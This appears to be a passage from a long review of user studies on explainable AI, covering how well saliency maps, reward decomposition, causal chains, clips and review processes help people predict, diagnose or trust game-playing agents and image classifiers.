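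In the game experiment, partial credit showed that many wrong answers were close. On the second move, 62% of people chose the same wrong square, which was among the agent's top four, so what looked like general failure was mostly a near miss. But when nearly everyone scores well, the scores can't distinguish between the explanations either. Right-or-wrong scoring had found no significant differences between the eight groups, and the new measures found only one. On the first move, people given one particular pair of explanations missed by 15 ranks on average, compared with 11 for people given none. This is weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.042 and about 11 people per group. A reanalysis of an earlier reinforcement-learning experiment, in which the agent had only four possible actions, found no significant differences.

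Loss in value also has problems. It needs a system that scores its options, such as a classifier that gives a probability for every label. It can understate serious mistakes. A drone may assign almost equal values to left and right, so an operator who predicts the wrong turn loses little value but will look for the drone in the wrong place. People can also do well on this measure just by being good at the task. A strong player will tend to predict strong moves, which a competent agent also scores highly, and so will lose little without knowing anything about this particular agent. Researchers could check for this by including positions in which the agent is known to play badly.

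### Whom did the explanation serve, and when?

*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to an experiment in which 69 people predicted 17 moves by a similar game-playing AI. Thirty-four people had the original explanations, and the other 35 had a version that the designers had revised to suit people who solve problems in different ways. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on only one move, while loss in value showed differences on six.

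In their comments, people pointed to a feature that only the revised version had, a list of the five moves the AI had rated highest on its last turn. More than a third of the group said it was useful. On three of the six moves, the game continued much as before, so picking from the old list usually gave a good prediction. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game, so the list was out of date, but people kept choosing from it. Averaging over all 17 moves could have hidden both effects, and people would probably have given the list a good satisfaction rating.

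Hamid and colleagues also compared people by problem-solving style, grouping together those with at least three of five traits, including caution about technology, low confidence in their technical ability and a habit of gathering all the information before acting. On one move, the revised version made this group's predictions worse, while the others did well with either version. On another move, it helped this group and made no difference to the rest. Women's predictions were significantly closer than men's with both versions, but this gap did not appear when predictions were scored only as right or wrong.

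These findings are more useful to designers as leads than as facts about kinds of users. The researchers identified the differences on single moves by looking at charts, and with 17 moves and several subgroups, some differences would appear by chance. Nobody played without explanations, so the gap between women and men may have nothing to do with how well the explanations worked for them. The finding about the outdated list is the most convincing, because the comments and the pattern of errors support the same account. It also suggests an easy fix, marking the list as out of date once the opponent has moved.

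### Does predicting a system mean understanding it?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a prediction task to test saliency maps on 1,150 people. According to the title, the ability to predict a system is necessary for understanding it, but a prediction task can only measure understanding if that ability is also sufficient, or nearly so.

The best argument that predicting a system's outputs shows understanding comes from tasks where people can't fall back on common sense. They can hardly beat chance on these tasks without having grasped something about how the system decides. And if two analysts would make the same predictions about every possible image, it is hard to see what one could understand about the classifier's behaviour that the other doesn't.

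*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that someone can reproduce a process without understanding it. It cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook well enough to produce sensible Chinese replies. Hoffman and colleagues cite experimental evidence from a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent, in which people could control a simulated factory well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong.

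Baer and colleagues also found that people can predict an AI's answers without correctly naming its rule. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 of 20 answers correctly with perfect heat maps, 12 named the rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have known more than they could put into words, since a pattern in a curve is hard to describe. People can also understand the rule and still predict poorly. With heat maps that were slightly off, 9 of the 17 people who named the rule predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly, perhaps because the maps highlighted the wrong part of the curve.

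Much of the disagreement depends on which cases the test includes. The argument for prediction applies to predictions on every possible input, while a real test includes perhaps 20. If the classifier may be reacting to bare ground instead of trucks, the test needs cases where the two rules give different answers, such as trucks on tarmac and bare ground without trucks. An analyst who also predicts those cases correctly probably understands the classifier well enough to judge its alerts. A developer needs to know more, because being able to predict that the classifier will react to bare ground isn't enough to know how to retrain it.

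## Do explanations of reinforcement-learning agents help people?

Explanations of RL agents have helped people in several experiments, sometimes a great deal, but some popular kinds have made little or no difference. The evidence is also thin. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), of which only 16 included a user study. Nearly all the experiments below use games or simulated robots, because researchers can then show every participant the same decisions by the same agent.

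### How the explanations are made

*Saliency maps* work much as they do for image classifiers, but can explain either an agent's action or the reward it predicts for that action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made such maps for a small strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four quadrants. They changed one property of an object at a time, such as removing an enemy tank, turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%, and then reran the agent's network. The more the output changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map. Changing whole objects should keep the altered input closer to a real game scene than blacking out pixels would.

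*Reward decomposition* splits the agent's expected reward into types. The agent learns a separate value $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type of reward $c$, and the total is their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

The agent still takes the action with the highest total, so the split doesn't change what it is trying to maximize. Suppose a drone gets rewards for reaching its target and penalties for damage, and has these expectations:

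| Action | Target | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly over the ridge | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Fly around it | 13 | −1 | 12 |

The drone flies around the ridge. The totals show the operator only that this route scores slightly higher. A bar for each type of reward also shows that the route gives up 5 points of target reward to avoid 7 points of damage. If the operator knows that the ridge is safe today, its −8 for damage looks like a mistake. The bars don't show when the rewards will arrive or what on the ridge led to the −8. A saliency map for the damage bar might show what led to it.

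*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that explains an agent's actions with *causal chains*, which connect an action to the rewards it eventually leads to. Researchers first draw by hand a graph of which variables affect which others, and through which actions. A program then estimates the size of each effect from the agent's training data. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, supply depots lead to more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks, the program compares the current number of depots (one) with the number at which barracks would have been the better choice (three). It answers that the agent needs more depots because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

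The causal graph describes the game as the researchers see it, so it may not match how the agent chooses its actions. To check, Madumal and colleagues used the causal model to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were correct up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but at most 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method can't handle well.

Only a model-based agent has a *search tree*. Such an agent has learned to predict how its world will change, and it tries out actions in these predictions before it acts. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes an agent that looks ahead in steps of 30 seconds, drops unpromising actions and estimates the value of the situations it might end up in. The full tree has perfect fidelity because the agent used it to choose the action, but it is far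 too big to read, so the interface shows part of it and lets people explore. A model-free agent, such as the tank, has learned only how much reward to expect from each action, so it has no tree to show.

Clips of similar training episodes are the easiest explanations to understand. The method of Towers and colleagues finds a moment in training that resembles the current one and plays a video of what the agent did next. Other methods let people choose the clips. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people looked for what triggered a driving agent's suspicious behaviour by searching for clips with a certain start and end, such as starting in lane 3 and ending in lane 4. One participant watched eight clips without seeing anything suspicious before narrowing the search, so these methods rely on people having good ideas about where to look.

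### The 4-Towers experiment

Oregon State University, one of the teams in DARPA's programme, tested saliency maps and reward bars in the tank game, which it called 4-Towers. The 124 participants were students who had never taken a course in AI, although 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. Each saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which quadrant the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations.

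After two hours, participants described how the agent made its decisions. Anderson and colleagues scored these descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25% each, with small bonuses for subtler points and small deductions for errors. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain.

The experiment is weak evidence that people need both reward bars and saliency maps. When the researchers compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). In the same comparison for saliency maps, the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). These larger groups include the people who saw both explanations, so the comparison can't show that bars alone are enough. Each explanation may have added something, but about 31 people per condition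 were too few to detect it.

The descriptions give a better idea of what the bars taught people. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximizes its score, 36 had seen the bars. So had all eight people who noticed a fault in the agent's expectations, and since only half the participants saw bars, this would happen by luck about once in 256 times. The agent expected large penalties for hitting its own side, although after training it did so only when it had no other option. The cause was the rule it learned by:

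$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\,].$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward of type $c$ that the agent has just received, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the agent's action there. The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.1, and the discount $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, was 0.9. During training the agent made some random moves to explore, so $a'$ was sometimes a pointless attack on a friend. The random moves stopped after training, but the agent's estimates still included the losses they had caused.

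The evidence that people learned something different from saliency maps is weaker. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when close to death had seen the maps, but seven or eight would be expected by chance.

Participants' predictions were less encouraging than their descriptions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. On four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. On three more, people who saw both explanations did worst and people who saw neither did best.

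Information overload is a likely reason for that last result. One person who saw both maps and bars found it "confusing all around". People without explanations could use a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy, which happened to work. Seeing both explanations also slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from maps alone and bars alone. People in that group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

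### Does it help if the agent plans ahead?

The Oregon State team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no model of its world. They therefore built a model-based agent for Tug-of-War, a game made with StarCraft II in which two players buy units every 30 seconds. Twenty-two students with no AI expertise then assessed an agent. Half saw the model-based agent's search tree, and the other half used the same interface for a model-free agent, which could show the possible actions but no predictions of what would follow.

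Dodge and colleagues counted the statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on an explanation:

| Kind of statement | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Drawing a conclusion from it | 9 | 16 |
| Reporting a fault or confusion | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people with the search tree made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 without it. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that people understood the model-based agent better. Nobody scored the statements for accuracy, and a search tree gives people more to talk about. In groups this small, a few talkative people could also account for much of the difference in the totals.

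### After-action review

Watching these sessions, the team noticed that participants had two jobs. They had to work out how the agent made decisions, and also invent a method for working it out. The US Army had faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it developed the after-action review to help soldiers learn from exercises. Oregon State adapted it into After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), in which a facilitator guides one or more assessors through seven steps:

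1. The facilitator describes the domain, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. They review what was supposed to happen at a decision.
4. An assessor says what actually happened.
5. An assessor says why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what they learned from this decision.
7. After going through steps 3 to 6 for each decision, an assessor writes down what they learned overall.

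In an early version, 11 people answered questions on index cards at every third decision of a 22-decision game. They predicted the next three rounds, watched them, described what had happened, and explained why, both before and after seeing the agent's explanation. They also said what they would change about the agent's decisions. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues report that participants found the process helpful for organizing their thoughts and could use the search tree to show that some of the agent's predictions were false.

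The team then ran a controlled trial in which people who knew strategy games well but had no background in AI looked for faults in the agent's reasoning. These faults had arisen naturally in training, and the researchers knew of ten. Two groups saw the same explanations, but only one followed the AAR/AI process. That group made 13.2 problem reports on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group (p < 0.0001).

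More reports could mean more false alarms, so the researchers also measured *recall*, the share of the ten faults that a person found, and *precision*, the share of the person's reports that described real faults. For example, if someone makes 12 reports, 9 of them about real faults, and finds 5 of the ten faults, their recall is 50% and their precision is 75%. The AAR/AI group did significantly better on both measures. Dodge and colleagues don't give the sample size in their account of the trial, but chance is unlikely to explain such a clear difference.

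Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, suggest that labeling the faults may have helped people recognize the general problem, not just single instances of it. According to Oregon State University, DARPA was impressed enough to extend the team's funding by a year.

This is the strongest result in Oregon State's series of studies, but it is evidence for the review process. Everyone in the trial had explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. People who followed the same steps while watching only the game might have found nearly as many faults. But the trial also suggests that experiments which give people an explanation without guidance on how to use it may underestimate how much it could help.

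### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues, working outside DARPA's programme, tested their causal chains on 120 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

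| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 53% |
| Variables that the action affects | 8.97 | 56% |
| Detailed causal chain | 10.20 | 63% |
| Simpler causal chain | 10.90 | 68% |

The percentages come from a second analysis in which "I don't know" received no credit. The simpler causal chain was significantly better than both no explanation and the list of variables, but the detailed version, which broke actions into smaller ones, was not. People did only slightly worse on the half of the test clips that required them to combine chains they had seen separately, which suggests they had done more than memorize a few answers.

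Participants who received explanations may have learned as much about StarCraft II as about the agent. Anyone who knows that depots lead to units, and units to victories, can predict many of the moves that any sensible player would make. A group that got a lesson on the game's strategy instead of explanations would have helped to separate the two kinds of learning.

People rated the simpler causal chain as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the list of variables, but none of the explanations significantly changed their trust in the agent. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, an increase in trust would have been unwarranted.

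### The case for measuring behaviour

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in the field rely too much on fidelity scores and users' opinions. They want researchers to test whether an explanation is actionable, meaning it can change what people do. They illustrate such tests with a small game in which an agent controls a soldier protecting farmers from skeletons.

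| Test | Example question | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the soldier move north or attack? | Shows little about long-term plans |
| Sub-goal | Is the soldier heading for the bridge? | Nobody has an objective way to define a sub-goal |
| Goal | Is the soldier protecting farmers or just hunting skeletons? | Researchers must train several agents with different goals |
| Counterfactual | What change would make the soldier act differently? | The smallest such change takes a lot of computing to find |
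| Teamwork | How well do the person and the agent do together? | Teams may do well without explanations |

Each test also limits which explanations researchers can use. An explanation that states the agent's next action would give away the answer to a question about that action, but it would be fair to use in a test about the agent's goals.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action, because people may do well by guessing or using common sense. They also call for shared benchmarks, and perhaps a public competition, much as DARPA planned in 2016. They would still collect ratings, to find out whether people's beliefs about an explanation match how much it helps them.

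### Can people identify an agent's goal?

Towers and colleagues ran the goal test with 100 people, using the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They trained four agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and a third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life as quickly as possible.

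Participants saw a game scene with an explanation and chose which of four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation, then rated how well that kind had helped them understand.

| Explanation | Correct | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar training episode | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
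| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |
| Guessing | 25% | – |

Only the clips clearly beat guessing for all four goals. The expected rewards, shown as a chart with a written summary, seem to come second, but their advantage came almost entirely from one goal. The agent that was trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs alone. They got that goal right 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three. If Towers and colleagues had replaced that agent with one that earned positive rewards, people using the chart would probably have done little better than guessing.

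The description of the next action also did well on only one goal, staying alive, with 46.5% of answers correct. This may reflect a bias, since people chose that goal in 144 of their 400 answers, apparently because they were reluctant to believe that an agent would try to lose. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. A map shows which objects influenced the agent, but a ghost can influence an agent whether it wants to eat the ghost, avoid it or run into it.

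The clips had a large advantage, but it is less clear that they worked as explanations. A clip shows the agent pursuing its goal, so ordinary footage of the same agent might have worked just as well. A comparison group that watched randomly chosen footage would have shown whether selecting similar episodes helps.

People's ratings were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the clips, and rated the reward chart lowest. When they were very confident in an answer based on the description, they were right only 21% of the time. With the clips, very confident answers were right 60% of the time and unconfident ones 31%, so confidence was more informative. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that they asked only four questions per explanation. Clearer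 instructions might have improved the results for the reward chart in particular, because people had to understand what a reward is to use the chart.

### Finding out why an agent failed

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, designed explanations for people who can't retrain an agent but can change its surroundings. If a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because it has an unfamiliar colour, for example, a worker could repaint the pallet. The method answers the question of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do what the user wanted:

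1. The user picks the action that the agent should have taken.
2. The agent's world model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. A *reverse world model*, trained on the same data in reverse order, works back from that state to the one that should have come before it.
4. The user sees this earlier state as an image, next to the state the agent was really in.

Seventy people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated world. The researchers had changed the world in a different way in each of four scenarios. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Random guessing would be right one time in 16, or about 6%. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of the 70 also saw images of what the agent had expected.

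| What the researchers did | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an object it needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a very large effect, and the images didn't make people slower. The hardest scenario involved removing something useless, which common sense suggests shouldn't matter. Only one of the 33 people without images found the cause, compared with ten of the 37 with images. That is a real improvement, but most people who had the images still didn't find the cause.

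However, the setting favoured the explanations. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging world so that it would fail when something moved. The agent therefore learned only that arrangement, and the images came close to showing it as it was before the change. Participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures. An agent trained in thousands of different kitchens would not have learned a single arrangement, and its images might be much less revealing. The experiment also didn't test whether people could rearrange the kitchen to make the agent succeed, only whether they could diagnose the failure.

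People who saw the images were more satisfied, found the task less demanding and reported more trust. The increase in trust is hard to interpret. It would be reasonable if they trusted the error reports more, but worrying if they trusted the agent more, since they had watched it fail four times.

### Can people read the explanation?

Some studies test whether people can extract information from an explanation, which is easier than understanding the agent. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) asked people whether a set of saliency maps matched a clip of Pac-Man they had just watched. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. People can evidently learn to match such maps to a scene, but they could do so by recognizing the ghosts' positions, without understanding why the agent chose its moves.

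*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) tested explanations of robots that cooperate on search and rescue. One was a chart showing which robots complete which tasks and in what order. The 116 participants answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same events. Another was a written answer to a question such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" People got 5.2 of 6 questions right when the program limited its answer to relevant robots and tasks, and 2.3 when it didn't. The unfiltered answers mentioned irrelevant fires and obstacles, and could leave out that the drone needs a ground robot's help.

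These results are useful for designing explanations. But many of the questions began with "Based on the explanation", so they tested whether people could apply the text to a map. People could have answered them correctly even if the text had been false.

The same limitation is more serious in the human study by Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*. Their method builds stand-ins for an agent, such as decision trees. They gave 50 people a tree for an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man and asked them on four occasions which action the tree would choose. In the paper's worked example, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above the threshold of 0.81, so the path goes right. Features 7 and 11 are 0.00 and 11.71, below their thresholds of 1.97 and 20.08, so the path then goes left twice and ends at action 7. A neural network produced these features and they have no known meaning, so a person could answer perfectly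 without learning anything about ghosts or dots.

Qian and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree, even if the agent would have acted differently. The study had no group with a different explanation or none, so even perfect scores couldn't show that the tree helped. The questions may also be flawed, because as printed they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the tree they refer to begins with feature 13. Qian and colleagues list the use of one game and one kind of stand-in as a limitation, and plan broader studies.

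In their computer tests with a spacecraft-landing game, one decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. Another stand-in matched the agent in 73% of states yet earned almost twice its reward. A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that a stand-in behaves like the agent over time, because a few different actions at critical moments can change the whole outcome.

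### Which results can be compared?

The headline numbers invite comparisons that the experiments can't support:

| Study | What people had to work out | With explanation | Comparison group or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | The agent's next action | 68% | 53% (no explanation) |
| Towers and colleagues | Which of four goals it had | 53% | 29% (next action described) |
| Singh and colleagues | What made it fail | 65% | 27% (no explanation) |
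| Boggess and colleagues | What follows from a text | 87% | 38% (unfiltered text) |

Filtered text has the highest score, but its questions were about the text itself, so the score doesn't show that it is the best explanation. The 65% in the coffee experiment and the 68% in StarCraft II aren't comparable either, because people had 16 possible answers in one and only a few in the other. Adjusting for guessing wouldn't make them comparable, because the tasks also differ in how much common sense helps.

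The four explanations in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment can be compared directly because the same people answered the same kind of question with each. The direction of the results can also be compared between 4-Towers and StarCraft II, because both experiments had people without AI training predict an agent's next move after studying earlier explanations, and both had a group without explanations. Causal chains improved predictions overall, while saliency maps and reward bars seemed to help at some decisions and hinder at others. However, the games, agents and participants all differed, so this is only a modest reason to prefer causal chains.

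The results for saliency maps are more consistent. On their own, the maps had no clear effect in 4-Towers, and people who used them to identify goals did no better than guessing. A developer who wants to show people what an agent is trying to achieve should probably try something else first. Information about the future, like that in the clips and the search tree, seems more promising, but the reward chart shows that it must also be in a form people can use.

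Participants in both the AAR/AI trial and the coffee experiment tried to find faults, but the AAR/AI trial varied the review process and kept the explanations the same, while the coffee experiment varied the explanations. A natural next experiment would give some people explanations, some the review process, some both and some neither.

None of these experiments had people make the decision an operator faces. Oregon State's guiding question was when someone would want the agent to play for them, and finding the agent's faults is a sensible step towards answering it. In a direct test, people would choose which games to give the agent and which to play themselves, and researchers would count the total wins.

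## What did the teams explaining image, text and driving systems find?

Most of DARPA's other teams worked on systems that classify images, answer questions about them or search video. These systems are closer to the analyst's classifier than a game-playing agent is. Four teams had different ideas of how an explanation might help. Rutgers tried to teach people what the AI would do by showing them well-chosen examples. SRI International gave people a way to check an unreliable answer. Researchers from the University of Texas at Dallas and the University of Florida studied whether explanations can correct a misleading first impression. Berkeley let people read a driving system's reasons and also give it advice.

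### Choosing examples that teach

The Rutgers method, *Bayesian teaching*, assumes that a good teacher picks the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right conclusion. Here the "right" conclusion is whatever the AI concluded, even if the AI was wrong. For the barn that a classifier called a flagpole, the method looks for two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that would make a learner say "flagpole". Yang and colleagues did this in four steps:

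1. Draw random pairs of training pictures from each category and combine them into about a million sets of four.
2. Give each set to a computer model that stands in for the human learner.
3. Compute the probability that this learner would give the photograph the AI's label.
4. Show people a set for which the probability is above 0.8.

If $E_1$ is the pair of examples from the category the AI chose and $E_2$ is the pair from the other category, the learner's probability for photograph $x$ is

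$$P = \frac{p(x \mid E_1)}{p(x \mid E_1) + p(x \mid E_2)},$$

where $p(x \mid E)$ measures how well the photograph fits the category that the examples suggest. Suppose the barn photograph has a fit of 0.09 with two flagpoles beside buildings and 0.01 with two close-ups of barn doors. The learner would say "flagpole" with probability 0.90, so this set is a good one. With two bare flagpoles and two ordinary barns, the fits might be 0.02 and 0.08. The probability would then be only 0.20, and the examples would mislead people about the AI.

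The same idea produces saliency maps if one treats pixels as the examples. The program covers the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that still let the classifier assign its label a high probability.

In the barn experiment described earlier, examples and maps together helped people catch the classifier's mistakes. The full experiment used 15 versions of the display and had 631 online participants, who each predicted 150 labels. Comparing the versions can also separate the effect of examples from that of maps.

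The maps seem to have helped people catch the classifier's mistakes, but people who saw them also became worse at predicting the labels it got right. On the log-odds scale used in the analysis, the gain on wrong labels (0.43) was no bigger than the loss on right ones (0.56). So the maps mostly made people doubt the classifier in general, and did much less to show them which labels to doubt. Doubt helped in this experiment because the classifier was usually wrong.

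The carefully chosen examples, by contrast, worked better than randomly chosen ones when the classifier was right but made no clear difference when it was wrong. The stand-in learner's probability also predicted how well people would do on the classifier's correct labels but not on its mistakes. A likely reason is that the stand-in was almost the same network as the classifier. Four well-chosen pictures can lead such a learner to repeat the classifier's mistake, but a person who can plainly see a barn is harder to persuade. This is the main limit of the design, since an analyst most needs help when the AI labels an image differently from how a person would.

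*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) describes a test of Bayesian teaching in which eight participants diagnosed collapsed lungs from chest X-rays and predicted the AI's diagnoses. Their predictions were reliable even after the analysis controlled for their own diagnoses, so they weren't just assuming that the AI would agree with them. According to Turek, these radiologists predicted the AI's diagnoses better than they identified the condition.

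They also had to decide whether to certify the AI. The researchers asked six of them whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis, and for those six, the decision mostly depended on that agreement. This is reasonable for a doctor who is usually right, but it means the AI can't correct the doctor's mistakes. With so few participants, the result is only weak evidence that experts may understand an AI well without using that understanding to decide whether to trust it.

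### A guessing game with an unreliable partner

*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes SRI's experiment, a version of Twenty Questions. The AI picks a secret image from a set of similar ones. The player types questions about it, such as "How many people?", and uses the AI's answers to guess which image it is. Players start with 10 points, lose one for every question and score nothing if they guess wrong.

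The AI often answers incorrectly, so the player has to work out which image would have led it to give that answer. In one game, the AI's answers suggested a toilet, and the fourth image clearly showed one. The explanations suggested that the AI had also detected a toilet in the fifth image, probably by misidentifying a sink or bathtub. The player asked whether there was a sink, and then correctly chose the fifth image.

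In the main experiment, 69 online workers played 1,469 games of five images each. One group saw highlights on the image regions that most influenced the AI's answer, a second saw five related questions with the AI's answers, and a third saw both. These three groups alternated between five games without explanations and five with them. A fourth group never saw explanations.

| Explanation | Games won with it | Games the same group won without it |
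|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Related questions and answers | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| All three groups | 69.3% | 64.3% |

Ray and colleagues report a gain of about 8 percentage points by comparing the explained games with everyone's first five games, including the fourth group's. Compared with the same players' own unexplained games, the gain is 5 points, which seems the fairer figure. Related questions helped most, and highlighted regions had no significant effect on their own. The explained games always came after a round of unexplained ones, so practice could account for some of the gain. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the fourth group didn't clearly improve with practice.

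In an earlier version, about 60 people could buy explanations for two points per question. Players bought them in 61% of games in the first half and 91% in the second. Spending points on an explanation is better evidence of wanting it than a high rating. Players won 47% of the games in which they bought at least one explanation and 28% of the others, but this comparison is unreliable because they chose when to buy, and the explanations included a list of objects the AI had detected in the secret image, which is a valuable clue in itself.

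The main experiment also gives some support to DARPA's claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. In games where most answers were wrong, players who got at least one reasonably accurate explanation won significantly more often than players without explanations (p = 0.013). This comparison somewhat favours explanations because it leaves out games in which all the explanations were bad. The accuracy of explanations correlated with the accuracy of answers, at 0.33 for highlights and 0.37 for related questions.

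Players rated each explanation before they knew whether they had won, and those who found the explanations very helpful did win more often. Ratings matched performance better here than in most of the experiments described so far, perhaps because players can tell at once whether an explanation has narrowed five images down to two, while people asked whether they understand an AI have no similar way to check. But players who already strongly suspected which image was correct may also have given higher ratings.

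Explanations that independent raters judged wrong made players lose more often, perhaps because they led players to reject correct answers. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, found the same problem in a controlled experiment with a video search tool. People who got inaccurate explanations performed worse and agreed with the system less than people who got accurate explanations or none at all. A developer who can't make an explanation accurate may therefore do better to leave it out.

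It is less clear that people react to inaccuracy itself. Nourani and colleagues point out that whether an explanation is true is separate from whether it makes sense to people. A false explanation that looks sensible might even make people agree more.

### First impressions

The Texas at Dallas and Florida team then studied how seeing a system's strengths or weaknesses first affects people. For *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), they gave students a tool that searches 30 cooking videos for an action, an object and a place, such as washing a carrot in the sink. The students had to decide whether the kitchen staff were following certain rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

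Four of the rules involved things the system recognised reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. A ninth rule checked whether students were paying attention. About half of the 110 students in the analysis got the reliable rules first, and the rest got the unreliable ones first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which marked the parts of a video that had led to the result and showed what the system had detected there and how confident it was.

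Students who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. These students also underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Students who saw the strengths first judged those strengths more accurately, but seem to have relied on the system too much afterwards.

Explanations had no significant effect on errors or on the time students took. Afterwards, students predicted whether the system would match each of 12 pictures to a search. They got 59.9% right if they had seen explanations and 60.1% if they hadn't, but those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions. They had also made fewer searches per rule, which could mean that explanations saved them work or that they checked less carefully.

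The design made some of the system's weaknesses hard to see. A search usually returned a short list of matching videos and a long list of the rest. Students could quickly spot a video that didn't belong among the matches, but to find one the system had missed, they had to look through the long list. Students who never opened a missed video couldn't benefit from its explanation. Explanations might have helped more in a tool that pointed people to the doubtful cases.

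Later work suggests that first impressions matter less than this experiment implies, at least in some tasks. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a supposed AI had drawn a box around a face. They either confirmed the box or moved it. In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60% of the photographs overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another and stayed constant for a third.

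The three groups placed the boxes about equally well, overlapping the true position by 75–76% on average, and gave the AI almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness. The order of the errors had one small effect, similar to the earlier result. When the AI's box was wrong and the face was hard to find, people who had seen most of the errors early placed their final boxes with an average overlap of 19% with the AI's, compared with 24% in the other groups.

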